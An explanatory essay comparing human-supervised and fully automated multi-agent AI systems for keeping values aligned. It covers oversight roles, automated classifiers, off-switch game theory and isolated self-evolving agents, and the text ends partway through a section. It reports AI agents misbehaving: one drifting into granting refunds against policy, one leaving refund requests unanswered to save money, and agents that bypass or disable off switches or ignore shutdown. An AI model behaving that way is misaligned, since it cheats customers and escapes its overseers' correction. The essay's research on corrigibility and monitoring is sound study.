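# Are mixed systems of humans and AI agents safer than fully automated ones for keeping values aligned?

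## What is being compared, and what would "safer" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves any action to the reader. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide work, exchange messages or check one another.

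A company can run such a group with or without people in it. In a mixed system, people hold roles that let them change what the agents do or the goals they pursue. A fully automated system runs without human decisions once somebody has started it. It may still contain automated checks, which are AI models or programs that approve or block an agent's actions in place of a person. Researchers and companies disagree about which kind of system is safer, and using these terms loosely makes the disagreement harder to settle.

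### A team of fifty agents

Suppose a retailer uses fifty agents to handle customer refunds. Some read the requests, some compare each order with the refund policy, some decide each case and send the money, and some write to the customer. DeepL already offers a refund agent that checks a request against a company's policy documents and can pause for human approval, and Microsoft describes a banking agent that routes refund approvals to a supervisor.

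Value alignment is the fit between a system's values and what the people it answers to want from it. "Values" here means whatever the system's choices consistently favour, and implies nothing about an inner life. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society". Those three parties may disagree. The retailer wants to pay few refunds, customers want many, and consumer law sets a minimum. For the refund team, the standard used here is the written policy, applied honestly and within the law.

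Value drift is a gradual change in what a system favours, away from the standard it started with. Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes an AI customer service agent that a customer persuaded to grant a refund against policy. The customer then posted a glowing review, and the agent began granting refunds more freely, although nobody had hacked it. Amla's interpretation is that the agent had started to optimise for customer satisfaction. The story is an anecdote, but it illustrates the term. Digital Today attributes a similar account to Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM.

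In a team, drift can also spread between agents, because one agent's output is another's input. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, pushed selected agents towards an extreme on one value at a time and tracked how far the effect spread. Some values barely changed and others spread widely, depending partly on which agents read which outputs. They conclude that alignment is a property of the whole system as well as of each agent. Measuring drift agent by agent can therefore be misleading. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares each simulated character's values in its first two conversations with its values over the full history. Few characters' values changed much, but the mix of values across the simulated society was still distorted.

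### Where a person can stand

People can hold at least five positions around the refund team:

- An approver of actions sees each payment before it leaves and accepts or refuses it.
- An approver of plans agrees to a course of work, such as refunding every order that a courier lost in March, and lets the agents carry it out.
- A monitor watches refunds go out on a dashboard and can halt them.
- An auditor reads a sample of last week's decisions.
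- A setter of goals writes the policy, the agents' instructions and the criteria for their training.

Plans are worth separating from single actions because people seem to treat them differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual permission requests.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such positions by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can step in to change or stop it. If the refund supervisor falls asleep, customers wait for their money in the first case and are paid without review in the second. An influential older scale of automation lists "the computer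 acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them.

The two approvers in the list are gates. The other three are on the loop. The monitor can act in real time, the auditor acts afterwards, and the setter of goals acts in advance by limiting what the agents may do. A review can happen after a delay and still count as real-time review rather than an audit. If the retailer holds all payments until a Friday review, Baum and Laux count that as real-time review with a delay, because the reviewer can still stop each payment before it takes effect. One person may hold several of these positions at once.

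Few companies would require a person to approve every step an agent takes. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose rules for when an agent must ask for approval and whom it must ask. For example, it might have to ask a manager in a particular reporting line when a large sum is involved or the model's confidence is low. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop, with fewer approvals, as confidence grows.

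### A scale of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. That makes autonomy a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers require it to consult someone before each step, and a simple one can run unattended for weeks.

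| Level | User's role | What it would look like in the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles each request and calls on an agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agents share the cases, and the clerk can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | Agents run the cases and ask the clerk for guidance, which they then work in |
| 4 | Approver | Agents run the cases and stop only at a blocker or a payment that needs sign-off |
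| 5 | Observer | Agents run everything, and the clerk has activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

When the user is human, levels 1 to 4 are mixed systems and level 5 is fully automated. Level 5 is a slightly awkward fit because it has an off-switch, but it is closer to full automation than to a mixed team, since the observer can stop the work but not redirect it.

An agent's level on this scale shows how much it defers, but whether it defers to a person or to another AI has to be checked separately. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, and note that in multi-agent systems the user is commonly another agent. A payment agent that waits for sign-off is therefore at level 4 even if the approver is a second AI model and no person sees the refund, which makes the system fully automated by the definitions above.

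The levels also have a gap at the other end. They describe involvement during a task, so they barely cover people who act between tasks. Suppose all fifty agents run at level 5, while a policy team reads the logs every Friday and rewrites the rules for the following week. No agent ever asks a person anything, but the system as a whole is still mixed because people change what the agents aim at.

### Four arrangements

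Automated checks can fill some of the same positions as people, so comparing mixed and fully automated systems means comparing four arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers something close to each.

With **agents alone**, the refund agents decide on refunds and pay them with no check in between. Users can run Claude Code this way by bypassing permissions, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

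**Agents with automated checks** have a separate model or program that examines each proposed payment and allows or blocks it. Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, sends each action through a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

In a mixed system of agents and people, a clerk approves, watches or audits the payments. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before running a command.

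In **agents with both**, the check handles routine cases and people handle those it cannot resolve. Auto mode partly works this way, because it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A company can also restrict what agents can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent's tools cannot damage anything outside it, and notes that it takes a lot of upkeep. A sandbox can be used with all four arrangements, so it is little help in choosing between them.

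Arguments for keeping people involved often compare mixed systems with agents working alone. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks "without human intervention" and argues that such agents fabricate information, misread ambiguous instructions, and leave nobody clearly accountable for the result. These problems are all real, but some are better reasons than others to hire a human supervisor. A second model that compares each refund with the order record could catch a fabricated purchase without a person's help. It would have more trouble interpreting an instruction whose meaning only the retailer knows, and it cannot be held liable in court for a mistake.

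The serious alternative to human participation is therefore agents with automated checks, and companies are already choosing it. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most paying Claude Code users in August 2026, after tests in which its classifier stopped dangerous commands more often than human reviewers did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report finds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to verify such oversight. Evidence that human supervisors are better than no oversight does little to help a company choose between a supervisor and a classifier.

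### Stopping an action and correcting an aim

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives the common broad meaning of "human oversight" as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system's operations or its effects. The term therefore usually covers two quite different tasks, influencing a single effect and influencing how the system operates from then on.

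Action review means deciding whether a single action or output should go ahead. For example, an agent might propose a $400 refund for a coat returned after the deadline, and a supervisor checks the order and refuses. Another agent may still propose the same thing for another late coat tomorrow. Value correction means changing the goals, rules or training that shape all later actions. For example, the policy team might notice that late returns are refunded whenever the customer mentions writing a review, so it rewrites the agents' instructions and removes customer ratings from the feedback they receive.

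Baum and Laux make a similar distinction between asking whether a decision was acceptable and asking whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Their distinction differs slightly from the one used here because they group the auditor with the monitor, since both react to decisions the system has made or is making. Here, an audit that ends in new rules or retraining counts as value correction.

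Somebody can be good at action review and still miss the need for value correction. In Amla's story, a supervisor who saw the extra refunds one at a time might have excused each one, because the problem was the pattern. Omissions are even harder to catch. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a simulated business competition run by the testing company Andon Labs. Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol won the competition even though it paid them $655. During one run, Opus 5 concluded that it could save money, with no clear penalty, by leaving requests for refunds unanswered. A reviewer of proposed actions, human or automated, can't block this, because an agent that ignores an email submits nothing for approval.

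The two jobs can support each other. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation and autonomous weapons, where the person prevents harm or authorises an action, and also to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. A supervisor's refusals can therefore correct the system's aims, if somebody collects them and acts on them. Cheng and Cheng suggest doing this. Under their proposal, frequent refusals may call for tighter constraints, and a long run of approvals may justify letting the agents stop asking, though that would make the system less safe if the approvals were careless.

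### Three measures of safety

*Harm done* is the plainest measure. For the retailer, it includes wrong refunds paid, valid refunds refused and customer data leaked, with more serious cases given more weight. How much harm a reviewer prevents depends on coverage and the catch rate. Coverage is the share of all relevant actions that the reviewer examines. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty actions stopped among those examined. If the reviewer samples at random, multiplying the two gives the share of all harmful actions stopped.

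An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose the agents make 10,000 decisions a day and 200 are wrong. Supervisors who examine a random 5% of decisions and catch 80% of the errors they see stop 8 wrong decisions (200 × 0.05 × 0.8). An automated check that examines every decision and catches half the errors stops 100. The supervisors would do better if they concentrated on large or odd refunds, and worse if they suffered from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests.

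*Whether harm can be undone* should be measured separately. The retailer can pay a wrongly refused refund the next morning, but it cannot recall customers' bank details from a public website. Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions on a single scale that combined severity and reversibility, with 0 for a fully reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for an action such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible, company-wide harm. A single score makes sessions easier to compare, but it can be unclear whether a high score reflects the size of the damage or its permanence. Permanence matters more as agents gain autonomy, because people then have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm, a concern that Inside Privacy reports from the International AI Safety Report.

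The remaining measure is *whether people can still change the system's aims later*. The extreme failure is loss of control, in which a system operates beyond anyone's control. ASIS International notes that regaining control could be expensive or impossible, and that experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is. The same measure applies to the refund team on a small scale. Somebody has to notice that the agents favour the wrong thing, know what to change and have the authority to change it, and the agents then have to behave differently.

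An error count does not show whether those conditions hold. The retailer might install a better check that halves its wrong refunds, and in the same quarter dismiss the last employees who understood how the policy, the instructions and the training fit together. Its record of harm would improve, but if the law on returns changed the following year, the check would keep enforcing the old policy and the company might have nobody left who could fix it.

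## Why would human participation keep an AI system's values correctable?

Supporters of mixed systems worry about cases like a retailer that keeps a good automated check but loses everyone able to change it. They usually give several reasons for keeping people involved without separating them. But the reasons support different human roles, and some don't justify having a person approve every refund. They also don't address whether a system will accept a correction when people know exactly what it got wrong. A body of theory built around a simple game with an off switch addresses that question.

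### Risk and the control people give up

The broadest argument is that people take on more risk as they hand more control to an AI agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gathered claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked what happens as autonomy increases across five levels, from models that have no influence on a program's next step to models that write and run new code. In their analysis, risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks.

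Their discussion of safety suggests that an agent that can create new procedures may find a way around its guardrails, because people write guardrails for the situations they foresee. For example, a refund agent limited to $500 per payment could refund $600 in two payments of $300.

This is reasoning about what could go wrong, without accident counts for each level of autonomy. The top level is also defined by what the agent can do, not by whether anyone reviews its actions. In manual mode, a coding agent writes new code but needs a person's permission to run it, yet it still has the ability that Mitchell and colleagues associate with full autonomy.

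Their historical example has a similar limit. In 1980, computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The case is a good reason to give someone the authority to question a machine. But a program can also compare independent sensors, and the people involved stopped a response without changing any system's aims. The argument from ceded control is therefore strong against agents working alone but much weaker against agents with good automated checks.

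Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, come closer to value correction because they define a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Such a system needs someone outside it with authority over its objectives, which a check on actions alone doesn't provide. Another of their 12 arguments is less convincing. They point out that AI trained on human data inherits bias and deceptiveness, traits that have persisted in people for generations, but the human overseer would then have these traits too.

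### Goals that people left unfinished

People rarely put everything they want into an instruction. Suppose the refund policy covers parcels that arrive "unreasonably late". A three-day delay may not matter for a phone charger, but it may make a wedding dress useless. An agent that can't ask a person has to guess, and fifty agents running on the same model may all make the same guess.

Zou and colleagues argue that mixed systems handle such cases better because an agent can ask for clarification before acting on a wrong assumption. Their position paper includes no measurements of its own. They acknowledge that different people give the same system different guidance, and that researchers often replace human participants with language models, which don't reproduce the variety of real human input. They also note that evaluations tend to ignore how much time and effort people spend. They list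 clearer accountability as another benefit, although a person's name on a decision doesn't prove that the person controlled it.

Only the retailer knows what it meant by an ambiguous policy, so agents still need to ask it even when a second AI model checks their work. The retailer needs to answer only once per ambiguity rather than once per refund, because the answer can become a rule that all fifty agents follow. But an agent that confidently misreads the policy won't ask, so someone also has to review its decisions from time to time.

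### Values that move

Even a system that never drifts can end up with the wrong values, because people change their minds. For example, customers might accept a retailer's use of their purchase histories to judge refund claims, but later find it intrusive. Agents that kept the original standard would no longer match what the customers want, and agents cut off from people would have no way to learn of the change. Jain and Bridgers (2024), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post based on work at Google DeepMind, argue on these grounds that people will probably have to keep confirming that AI systems act according to human values.

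The main objection is that an AI could predict the change. If it can forecast what a committee of customers and managers would decide next year, it can act on the forecast without the committee ever meeting. This might even be safer in one respect, since a capable AI could manipulate a real committee. People also report their own values unreliably. Their answers vary with the framing of a question, and someone may judge a single case one way and then endorse a general principle that contradicts that judgment.

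But the forecasts have to be checked against what people actually decide. A long record of accurate forecasts would justify asking people less often, but not ceasing to ask them, because a record is little evidence of accuracy on new kinds of cases. Predicting a decision also doesn't confer the authority to make it, just as accurate polls don't replace an election.

The objection still leaves a case for periodic human input into the rules, through the auditor and whoever sets the goals. That case gives no reason to have a clerk approve each payment, because customers' attitudes to privacy don't change from one refund to the next.

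### Choices with no best answer

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang says she thinks machines that make choices for people are inevitable and that efforts to confine them to giving advice will fail. She focuses on what she calls hard choices, in which the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as with careers in medicine and architecture.

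Parity differs from equality in how a small improvement affects a choice. If two refunds are equally good uses of $50, an extra dollar of benefit from one should make it the better choice. But a slightly higher salary in one career usually doesn't decide whether to become a doctor or an architect.

The refund team could face such a choice if the retailer set aside a fixed sum for goodwill payments, which could go to loyal customers with small grievances or to new customers with larger ones. An agent that scores every option with a single number will always produce a ranking, but Chang objects that the ranking is false. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports her view that forcing a ranking on such options distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Chang also rules out tossing a coin. She allows random selection when the chooser is uncertain,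 the options can't be compared, or a relevant concept is vague, but she holds that parity is none of these. Her earlier paper *Hard Choices* (2017) also distinguishes hard choices from ignorance and incomparability.

Her remedy is for the AI to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who settle them by commitment. The retailer might commit to being a company that puts loyalty first, for example, and that commitment would then count as a reason in later cases. An engineer could program the agents to pick a side and stick to it, but the retailer would then have a consistent policy that nobody in the company had chosen.

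Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* concludes that delegation should depend on the structure of a choice and the values involved, not simply on how much is at stake. A large refund with a clear answer could go to an AI agent, while a small goodwill payment might need a person. Most approval rules escalate by amount instead, so if Chang is right, companies are routing decisions badly.

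Someone who thinks that every set of options has a true ranking, however hard to discover, will object that Chang's cases are ordinary uncertainty and so give humans no special role. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome for machines to leave gaps in human responsibility, which suggests that people may have good reason to hand over some painful choices. Himmelreich (2026) opposes human oversight more generally in *Humans Out of the Loop*. He argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He recommends that they commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

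In Himmelreich's difficult cases, the AI's advice is better than the person's judgment, so some answers must be better than others. Chang's cases have no better or worse answers, so an AI's greater accuracy doesn't help. Himmelreich's point does count against letting people decide which cases deserve their attention, but Chang gives that job to the machine. The main weakness of her proposal is that a machine may not be able to do this reliably. Even if it can, the person's contribution is again a commitment that can govern many later cases, which is closer to setting goals than to reviewing actions.

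### Why an agent would accept correction

People can correct the agents' values only if the agents don't resist. AI safety researchers have long worried that they might. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people modify it or turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that uncertainty about what people want can give an agent a reason of its own to be corrigible.

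Their game has one person and one robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*. The robot doesn't, but it has probabilities for the possible values and aims to get the person as much value as it can. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

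Suppose a robot's action is worth 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Acting at once yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. Switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a rational person to decide, the person allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −100, so the average is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. Waiting beats acting at once by 5, the expected harm that the person prevents.

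The robot gives up nothing by waiting. A rational person switches it off only when the action would have been bad by the robot's own standard, so the switch brings it information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and E means the average over the robot's probabilities. They prove that Δ is never negative when the person is rational, and that it is strictly positive when the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

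The robot has an incentive to wait only if it is uncertain about *U* and the person's decision depends on *U*. If the decision were unrelated to *U*, like a lightning strike that cuts the power, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that puts the chance of harm at 0.001 gains only 0.1 by waiting, and a robot that is certain gains nothing.

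### What a fallible reviewer is worth

Real reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Let *d* be the catch rate, *f* the false-block rate (the share of good actions stopped by mistake) and *c* the cost of one review. Waiting now yields 9.5 × (1 − *f*) from the good actions that get through, minus 5 × (1 − *d*) from the harmful ones that get through, minus *c*. Subtract the 4.5 available without any review, and the reviewer adds

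5*d* − 9.5*f* − *c*.

If the units are dollars and a review takes one minute of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, then *c* is 0.50.

| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Inattentive | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Blocks 5% at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

All three reviewers refuse the same share of good actions, *f*. Only the careful one is worth paying, but a manager who saw only how often they refused would have trouble telling them apart. Before counting the cost of the clerk's time, review breaks even when the share of harmful actions caught, *d*, is 1.9 times *f*. With *f* at 0.05, the reviewer must therefore catch at least 9.5% of harmful actions, or 19.5% once the clerk's minute is included.

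The result also depends on how common harm is. With the same payoffs, if one action in 200 is harmful instead of one in 20, the formula becomes 0.5*d* − 9.95*f* − *c*. The careful reviewer then loses about 0.05 per action even before subtracting *c*, because mistaken refusals lose more than the few prevented disasters save. This is a reason to send reviewers only the suspicious cases.

Under this formula, an automated check is better than a human reviewer if it has the same *d* and *f* and costs less, so the choice between them depends largely on measured catch rates. The formula leaves out anything that happens after the action, such as the benefit to every later refund if a reviewer's refusals lead to a better policy.

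By the same sum, an agent that shares the retailer's payoffs, counts the cost of review and estimates *d* and *f* correctly does better to wait for the careful reviewer but bypass the inattentive one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the case for bypassing a person with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In their model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when little is at stake. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives a threshold for deferring under that model. If the agent's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, the agent defers only while the size of μ is at most σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent that expects a gain of 0.4 defers and one that expects 0.6 doesn't. If β doubles,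 neither defers.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proved that when the person is imperfectly rational, an agent without uncertainty will disable its off switch. But designers can't simply make an agent more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent less confident than its evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

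Designers also cannot safely lead the agent to overestimate its reviewer. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, note that this would preserve deference, but the agent would then treat every careless approval as reliable evidence about what people want. ("CIRL" is a family of games in which an AI learns a person's goals by observing and asking.) A careless reviewer could then undermine the correction of the agent's values as well as the review of its actions.

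### Where the result breaks down

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant, but agents often know things that their reviewers don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which even a perfectly rational person is better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask. A person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for. If the code matches the system, the payoff is 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, with a payoff of −1, while code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, with a payoff of −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

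If the assistant always asks, the user can't judge the code, so her best policy is to approve it whenever she has version 2.0, which gives an average result of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

If the assistant can tell the supervisor everything it has seen, the problem goes away, because she can make every decision herself at no loss. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person only somewhat more information, or letting the two communicate only in a limited way, can make an optimal assistant defer less. For the refund team, the practical lesson is to show the supervisor the evidence for a payment along with the approve button.

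Repeated interaction can also make agents less deferential. In Freedman and Gleave's version with many rounds, an agent may stay on after the person tells it to shut down, because it could still learn about other actions and be useful later. Letting the person reply "not that, but stay on" restores deference. Freedman and Gleave also think the failures are fairly mild, since their disobedient agents typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to take the action the person refused.

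Other objections concern the agent's own reasoning. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, wants people to be able to redirect a system even when its code contains errors. Such errors are the most serious problem for value correction, because people most need to correct a system when its designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the probabilities that lead the system to defer.

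Some researchers therefore try to get deference without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference and access to the off switch above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs and so would have no reason to resist shutdown. However, it also describes a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows every instruction literally. A company that wants reliable correction may therefore have to accept some worse decisions.

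### Deference in a group

Agents that would each defer to a human when working alone may stop deferring when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues show this with two agents that each control one advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a modest profit and the other's to make a loss. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60.

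When the other agent is switched off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. When both are active, the only stable outcome (leaving aside random strategies) is that both launch without asking. An agent that waits lets the manager choose to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, and launching first prevents this. Both agents expect to do worse when both launch, getting −0.10 and 0.10 instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they would expect if both waited.

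Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the values of the agents' actions simply add up, because individual deference then carries over to a group of any size. Refunds on unrelated orders come close to this, but refunds from a shared monthly budget don't, because each payment affects what the others can achieve. The model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate, and either assumption could make the problem seem more or less serious than it would be in practice. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that agents' actions are nearly independent, or rewarding agents for waiting together. A retailer that tests its refund agents one at a time would learn little about whether the whole team will wait for its supervisor.

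## Do the values of AI agents drift when no person takes part?

In the off-switch game, an agent always wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. Designers count on this aim to give agents a reason to defer to a supervisor. Agents that keep learning from one another might lose the aim, and they would then lose that reason to defer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that agents learning without outside input always lose their safety eventually. They claim that no society of agents can keep improving itself, stay isolated and stay safe all at once, which they call the self-evolution trilemma. Their proof supports a need for outside information, but a person is only one way of supplying it. If the proof showed that agents need people to stay safe as they learn, it would be a much stronger argument for human participation than the risks of ceding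 control.

### How the trilemma works

Wang and colleagues treat an agent as a set of probabilities over everything it might write. They compare these with an ideal set, written π*, in which each output has the weight it should have under human standards. Nobody can write π* out in full, so it serves only as a fixed point to measure from. The distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ π*(*z*) × log(π*(*z*) / P(*z*)),

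where P(*z*) is the probability that the agents produce output *z*, and the sum runs over all outputs. Suppose the retailer wants its refund agents to decide 80% of ambiguous claims themselves and ask a supervisor about the other 20%. Agents that do exactly this have a divergence of 0. If they ask only 2% of the time, it rises to 0.30, and at 0.2% it reaches 0.74. The measure is harshest on agents that have almost stopped doing something they ought to do.

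Learning proceeds in rounds. The agents pool their outputs, perhaps filter them, and draw a sample of *N*. Each agent then adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make that sample as probable as possible. The group is isolated if the human standard has no further influence on this process beyond what the current parameters already contain. With Θₜ standing for all the agents' parameters at round *t*,

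P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).

Isolated agents may still carry a great deal of human influence from their original training. They just don't receive any more.

A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then applies:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the retailer tossed a coin to choose between a 30-day and a 60-day return window, and told the agents the result. The agents now hold one bit of information about the policy. If they lose it, they cannot recover it by talking among themselves, because nothing they can consult depends on the coin.

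Wang and colleagues use sampling to explain why the agents' values would drift. If an output has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from all *N* samples is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is about 37% for any large *N* when *p* is 1/*N*. So if one case in 10,000 leads the agents to ask about a dead customer's account, and each round draws 10,000 cases, more than a third of rounds will contain no example. Training in those rounds does nothing directly to preserve the behaviour. The chance of a gap would be below 1% if the behaviour were five times as common, and 90% if it were a tenth as common. Many safety behaviours are rare because agents seldom meet the cases that call for them.

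The divergence can then grow either because agents replace the lost behaviour with something unsafe, or because their outputs stay safe but become less and less varied, for example when they answer every hard case with the same polite refusal.

### What the proof leaves open

The data processing inequality rules out gains in information about the standard but doesn't require losses, so the agents can retain all their information about it through repeated rounds of training.

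The amount of information agents hold about a standard also doesn't determine how well they follow it. Agents that always did the opposite of the return policy would still hold the full bit, since anyone watching them could work out the policy. Agents can also behave better without learning more about the standard, by acting on what they already know. The model in the trilemma paper allows for this because agents may filter their own outputs before training. If 90% of outputs are safe and the filter discards half of the unsafe ones, about 95% of the training sample is safe. The filter doesn't break isolation if it relies only on the agents' existing parameters. It might get worse as those parameters change, but the inequality doesn't imply that it must.

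The sampling argument also has a gap, because missing a behaviour for one round isn't the same as losing it. The simplest possible learner sets each output's probability equal to its share of the latest sample. A behaviour with probability 1/*N* then vanishes from 37% of groups in one round. In the other 63% it appears 1.6 times on average, so its average across many groups doesn't fall. The loss is one-way only because a group can never again sample a behaviour whose probability has reached zero. With this learner, about 73% of groups lose the behaviour within five rounds and 91% within twenty.

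Language models don't learn like this, because training on one kind of case changes how they handle others. An agent that often asks about unclear dates may keep asking about dead customers' accounts even if none has come up lately. Wang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that if neither a behaviour nor anything close to it appears in a round's sample, its probability falls on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. The steady decay comes from this assumption, which is plausible and testable but doesn't follow from isolation.

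The paper's abstract calls a safe, isolated, self-improving society impossible, but the formal result is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety once parts of the safe range have become rare. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined whether agents modified their models, memories, tools or workflows. In one case, a computer-using agent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Even so, the survey is more cautious and leaves open whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

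Many deployed agents aren't repeatedly retrained, so a proof about repeated retraining doesn't show that their values will drift. For example, a retailer that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it. The model stays the same until the vendor replaces it, but the retailer's refund agents change through their notes, conversation histories and instructions. Such agents can still drift because of what they read.

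Ending isolation also doesn't require a person on duty. Wang and colleagues propose periodic human review, but also a program that filters training data against fixed rules, a saved copy of the original model to roll back to, and a regular supply of outside data. Each of these preserves or adds information about the human standard. Wang and colleagues also suggest making outputs more random and deleting old memories. Random sampling may keep rare behaviours from disappearing, but neither step supplies outside information, so by the paper's inequality neither can restore knowledge of the standard once the agents have lost it.

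As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, fixed rules miss risks that their writers didn't foresee. Such rules also go out of date. The trilemma therefore adds to the case for periodic human input into the rules and for keeping a written copy of the standard where the agents can't alter it.

### Twenty rounds without outside input

Wang and colleagues also ran two small isolated systems of agents for 20 rounds. The agents were built on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. In one system, a questioner agent wrote questions, a solver agent trained on them by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and the solver's results then updated the questioner. In the other, one agent per round discussed a topic with all the others, and a memory module stored a summary for later use.

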